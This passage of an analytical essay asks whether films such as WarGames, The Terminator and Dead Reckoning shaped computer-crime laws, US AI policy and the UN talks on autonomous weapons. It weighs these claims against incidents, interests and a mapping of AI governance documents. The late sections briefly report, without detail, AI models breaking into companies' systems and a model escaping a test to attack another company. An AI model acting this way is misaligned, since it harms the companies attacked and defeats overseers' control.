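The note doesn't mention the film. According to the note, the draft now covered computers as well as telecommunications, which "significantly changes the scope" of the policy. That fits Kaplan's account well, since Reagan had asked about computers. But the NSA's own interests could also explain the change, because it prepared the first draft and the wider scope gave it more to do. The final directive justifies the change on the grounds that the old distinction between telecommunications and computers was disappearing, which was true regardless of *WarGames*. An undated White House draft also covers foreign governments that buy property from which they could eavesdrop, a subject left over from Carter's policy.

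Vessey could answer quickly because specialists had worried about the problem for years. In 1967 Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the military, had warned that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared network. Officials took little notice. When the two screenwriters of *WarGames* asked Ware whether a teenager could reach a military computer by telephone, he had already helped design software for the real one. He said yes, because some officers left a connection open so that they could work from home at weekends. Ware's warning reached the president only after 16 years, through the screenwriters.

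Without the film, the government would probably still have replaced Carter's directive in the mid-1980s, though perhaps later and with one that dealt less with computers. The film also didn't stop Congress from overriding the new directive with a law by Representative Jack Brooks, who objected to giving a spy agency authority over private computers.

### The computer crime law

Legislators were working on computer crime before *WarGames* opened, though people also credit the film with the first federal laws against hacking, which Congress passed in 1984 and expanded in 1986. Senator Abraham Ribicoff had introduced a computer crime bill by 1980, and several states had passed laws of their own. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) is the transcript of a 23 September 1982 hearing on another such bill, more than eight months before the film opened.

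At the hearing, a Justice Department official described how prosecutors had to charge computer crimes under theft or fraud laws that fit them poorly. In one case, a man stole software by dialling into his former employer's computer. He made 50 calls, and prosecutors could bring the fraud case in federal court only because two of them crossed a state line. But the official admitted that he had no statistics on computer crime and couldn't say "in all candor" that the country clearly needed a new law.

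Two events the following summer added the urgency that had been missing. *WarGames* was in cinemas when news broke that a group of Milwaukee teenagers called the 414s had hacked into computers around the country, including one at a cancer hospital in New York. The investigation had begun before the film came out, and the Associated Press (2015) calls the timing accidental. *Attacks on computers*, a conference paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, records that Congress held several days of hearings on the 414s and similar enthusiasts in that session and had six computer crime bills in the House alone.

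At a hearing in September 1983, Representative Dan Glickman showed about four minutes of the film to explain the problem before one of the 414s testified. Hack Curio, a website about hacker culture, reports that legislators also screened it while working on the 1986 law. The film helped them quickly explain modems to colleagues who had never used one, but they had drafted the basic provisions years earlier. Congress would very likely have passed a federal law without the film, given the bills, the state laws and the 414s.

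*WarGames* may have had more effect on whom legislators pictured as computer criminals. Dishonest employees with authorised access were a far greater risk at the time than outsiders, but the film and the 414s both focused the debate on clever teenagers.

### Biden and the Entity

The claim that *Dead Reckoning* helped inspire Biden's AI order rests on one remark. *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports that Biden watched the film one weekend at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. In the film, a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Two days later, Fortune (2023) quoted the remark as evidence that the film had "helped inspire" the order. But Reed implied nearly the opposite, since he took for granted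 that Biden was worried before he saw the film.

Boak and O'Brien describe months of preparation. Biden's science advisers discussed AI at two meetings, and his cabinet discussed it at two more. In June, before the film's release, he met civil society groups in San Francisco. In July, his staff obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading companies. Civil rights groups and trade unions were pressing the White House to deal with harms that were already happening, such as mistaken arrests based on facial recognition.

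The contents of the order match those meetings. It required leading developers to share safety test results with the government and covered privacy, civil rights and workers. It also called for labels on AI-generated material, which Boak and O'Brien trace to the fake pictures and cloned voices that Biden's staff had shown him. The Entity also imitates a voice in *Dead Reckoning*, so the film may have strengthened that worry. But the order would almost certainly have looked the same if Biden had picked another film. The change of president had a far greater effect, because Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

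### Killer robots in Geneva

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, chose a name that recalls science fiction when they began the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. The first *Terminator* film was then 29 years old, and the Pentagon had already issued a policy on such weapons in November 2012. Several leading campaigners had previously worked for bans on landmines and cluster bombs, and they used the same methods again.

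The campaign has also used fiction made for the purpose. In *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film by the Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, palm-sized drones use face recognition to find and kill people. Campaigners showed it to diplomats at the United Nations in Geneva, where countries had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014. Unlike the machines in *The Terminator*, the drones do exactly what their owners want, so the danger is misuse.

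Years of talks have produced modest results. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the countries agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to making it binding. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had wanted to start negotiations on firmer rules. Campaigners, who say most countries supported work towards a treaty, accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

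The procedure explains much of this. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member countries can block a treaty even if a film has persuaded all the others. The members did agree in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons, which no army had yet used widely, because the major powers had less to lose. No famous film had built support for that ban.

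Films probably helped the campaign against killer robots get into newspapers. They explain public opposition less well, since Young and Carpenter found that the "killer robot" label made no significant difference to the public's view of the weapons. Without the films, the campaign would have needed another name, but each country would have taken the same side.

### *The Terminator* in debates

Politicians and officials invoke *The Terminator* both to warn about AI and to dismiss such warnings. In 2016, General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the American armed forces, used the term "Terminator conundrum" for the question of whether to build machines that decide to kill. The next year he told a Senate committee that robots should not be in charge of taking human life. In June 2025, Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, objected to a proposed ten-year ban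 on state AI laws, saying she wouldn't vote for the development of Skynet.

The Senate removed that ban by 99 votes to 1. This is the nearest thing to a case of Skynet fears changing legislation, but Greene's main complaint was that the ban took power away from the states. Other opponents wanted to keep state laws that protect children, or musicians whose voices AI can copy, so a senator could have voted to remove the ban without thinking about machine uprisings.

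Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman with a master's degree in AI, told *The New York Times* in 2023 that he spent a surprising amount of time explaining to colleagues that the main dangers of AI would not come from evil robots with lasers for eyes. If he is right, some legislators do get their first ideas about AI's dangers from films. In Britain, witnesses who worked on AI told a House of Lords committee that Hollywood had given the public too dark a view of the technology, according to the committee's 2018 report.

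The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics opens with Frankenstein's monster, the Golem and Karel Čapek's robots, and later comments on Asimov's laws. In it, Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, to settle who pays when a robot causes damage. The Commission never proposed such a status, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 doesn't include one.

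These are anecdotes, and a fair test would need to track how often legislators mention films and how they then vote. But they do suggest that a famous title is useful to a speaker who has already chosen a side.

### The claim that narratives govern

Some scholars think this underestimates stories. Boine argues in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* that stories are "central drivers" of AI law across borders. In her view, officials fall back on plots they know when they face a technology that even experts don't fully understand, and each plot makes certain responses feel natural.

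Her main case begins with AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that beat two of the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017. Go has deep cultural importance in China, and two months after the second match, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that frightened Americans into a space race. American writers then described a new Cold War, and a national commission on AI took up the theme in 2021. Boine connects this to American subsidies for making computer chips and to military aid for Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. She argues that people who believe they are in a cold war adopt policies that help start one.

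The last step is the most persuasive, because it describes a mechanism, not just a resemblance. If each side expects the other to race, each has a reason to race, as in the two-developer game described earlier. The other steps are less convincing. A government can hardly write a national strategy in two months, and Boine notes that many countries were publishing AI strategies at the time, with Canada first. Americans also had a material reason to subsidise chip factories, since a war or an earthquake in Taiwan could cut off their supply.

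In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) make a related argument that three rival visions of AI each narrow the choice of policies. They analysed one text for each vision: a warning about extinction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technological progress, and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute that studies present harms. They argue that the first vision leads to central control, the second to deregulation, and some versions of the third to the belief that reform is futile. They don't trace any of the texts to a particular law, so their study shows how a story could limit legislators' choices but doesn't show that this has happened.

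Neither paper is mainly about fiction. Boine mentions Frankenstein and HAL as old influences on how societies think about machines, but her case studies concern historical analogies and beliefs about what AI is, and she says the stories in question "are not meant to be fictional". A reader could accept her whole argument and still doubt that *The Terminator* has affected any law. Looking at many laws and proposals at once helps test whether fiction has influenced them.

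### What a thousand documents cover

If films set the agenda, the risks most prominent on screen should also be prominent in legislation. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (April 2026) allows a rough comparison. It covers more than 1,000 laws, proposals, standards and similar documents, collected by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

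A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated how well each document covers each of the repository's 24 risks. CSET and the MIT researchers chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents for the pilot. The table lists the five risks that the most documents cover and the five that the fewest cover. It repeats the verdicts on fiction and the Delphi panel's estimates of the chance of catastrophe from the earlier table of all 24 risks.

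| Risk | Coverage in documents | Coverage in fiction | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that attackers can break into or manipulate | Among the most | Matched | — |
| Governance failure | Among the most | Sparse | 14% |
| Unreliable systems | Among the most | Sparse | — |
| Leaking or guessing private information | Among the most | Matched | — |
| Systems whose decisions nobody can explain | Among the most | Sparse | — |
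| Mistreatment of AI that may be sentient | Among the least | Overrepresented | No usable rating |
| Multi-agent risks | Among the least | Sparse | 5–10% with mitigations |
| Devaluation of human work and creativity | Among the least | Sparse | — |
| Power centralization | Among the least | Sparse | 18.0% |
| Environmental harm | Among the least | Sparse | 17% |

A risk's prominence in fiction doesn't reliably predict its place on this list. Three of the five best-covered risks appear in hardly any famous stories. AI personhood, the subject of *Blade Runner* and of nearly a third of Hammele's films, is at the bottom. AI pursuing its own goals, the most common danger in the best-known films, is in neither the top five nor the bottom group.

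The risk of concentrated power is also evidence against fiction's influence on legislators, though less clear evidence. Audiences have often seen ruthless owners and all-powerful companies, as in *Metropolis*, *Alien*, *Elysium* and *Tron: Ares*. But these are usually the background to another danger, so the table marks the risk as sparse.

The documents don't closely match the experts' priorities either. Few documents cover power centralization or environmental harm, although the Delphi panel took both seriously. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that coverage may reflect how mature a topic is in policy debates and how easily it fits established legal concepts. That seems right, because governments had rules on privacy and computer security long before ChatGPT, and legislators can extend an old rule more easily than write a new one.

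The mapping has serious limits. Most of the documents are American, in English and proposed at the federal level, so it mainly records what members of Congress and federal agencies have suggested, much of which never became law. The model also tends to rate a document as covering risks it doesn't cover if the document uses the language of governance. Almost any bill about AI uses such language, which makes the high ranking of governance failure especially doubtful. The method was tested on only six documents before it rated a thousand, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative is still validating the results.

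The collection includes only documents that directly address AI, so it leaves out general laws on monopolies, pollution and electricity supply. A government could use those laws against concentrated power or a polluting data centre without mentioning AI.

Films might also influence legislators in a way that this comparison can't detect. A congresswoman who thinks robot rights belong in *Blade Runner* may avoid the subject because she fears ridicule. The absence of AI welfare from the documents would then be a sign of fiction's influence. The comparison is therefore evidence against the idea that legislators regulate what they see on screen, but it doesn't rule out this subtler effect.

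### Bills and ballots in late 2026

The data behind the mapping date from 23 March 2026, before the year's most serious incidents. By December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes the proposals.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm outsiders in ways that nobody intended,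 and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

The events of the previous months explain the timing of these bills better than the takeover films do. Both the bills and the films are about powerful machines that might do something terrible, but the films had been famous for decades without producing such bills. In the months before the bills appeared, AI models had broken into real companies' systems, more than a thousand AI workers had asked for help in slowing down, and the head of Anthropic had proposed outside evaluators with an employee's access. The SAFE AI Act contains a very similar idea, and no famous film ends with an inspector working inside the company. The liability rule also fits the break-ins closely, since nobody had intended them.

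Old films may still have made the incidents easier to understand. A legislator who hears that a model escaped from a test and attacked another company can already picture what might come next. Fiction would then strengthen legislators' reactions to real events, which is plausible but hard to measure.

Voters have acted on a danger that popular fiction hardly covers. On 3 November 2026, people in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, as Capital B reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers*. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

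Few of these voters can have been thinking of the little-seen *Eddington*. They didn't need a film to notice their electricity bills or the building site. Their votes also show a gap in the mostly federal collection of documents, where environmental harm is among the least covered risks. Fiction could still matter for other subjects. A danger that people can't yet observe, such as an AI takeover, may depend much more on stories for attention.

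### Incidents, interests and existing law

In each of the best-documented cases, factors other than films explain most of the result. Policymakers often started from existing law, as when officials rewrote Carter's directive. Incidents largely determined when they acted, as with the 414s in 1983 and the break-ins of 2026. Organised interests strongly influenced the content. The NSA drafted a policy that enlarged its own role, civil rights groups pressed Biden, and military powers weakened the agreement in Geneva.

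These causes are hard to separate from stories, since lobbyists tell stories too. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study by the political scientist Onur Bakiner of 302 responses to the EU's draft AI Act. In those responses, companies, campaigners and others described AI in conflicting ways, each with different implications for the law. But a company that pays for lobbying would oppose costly rules under almost any description of AI, so its interests probably shape the story it tells.

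Film and television seem to have the best chance of changing policy when experts have already established the facts and politicians have failed to act on them. *WarGames* met this condition because Ware and his colleagues knew the answer to Reagan's question. The strongest recent example is *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, ITV's series about the British Post Office's faulty accounting software, broadcast in the first week of January 2024. On 10 January, the prime minister announced a law to clear the convicted branch managers, and Parliament passed it in May.

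A judge had found in 2019 that the Post Office's Horizon software was unreliable, and a public inquiry was already under way, but by January 2024 courts had overturned only about a tenth of the more than 900 convictions. The ITV series *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* contained little that ministers couldn't have read in the judgment, but it made millions of voters angry about the convictions in the same week.
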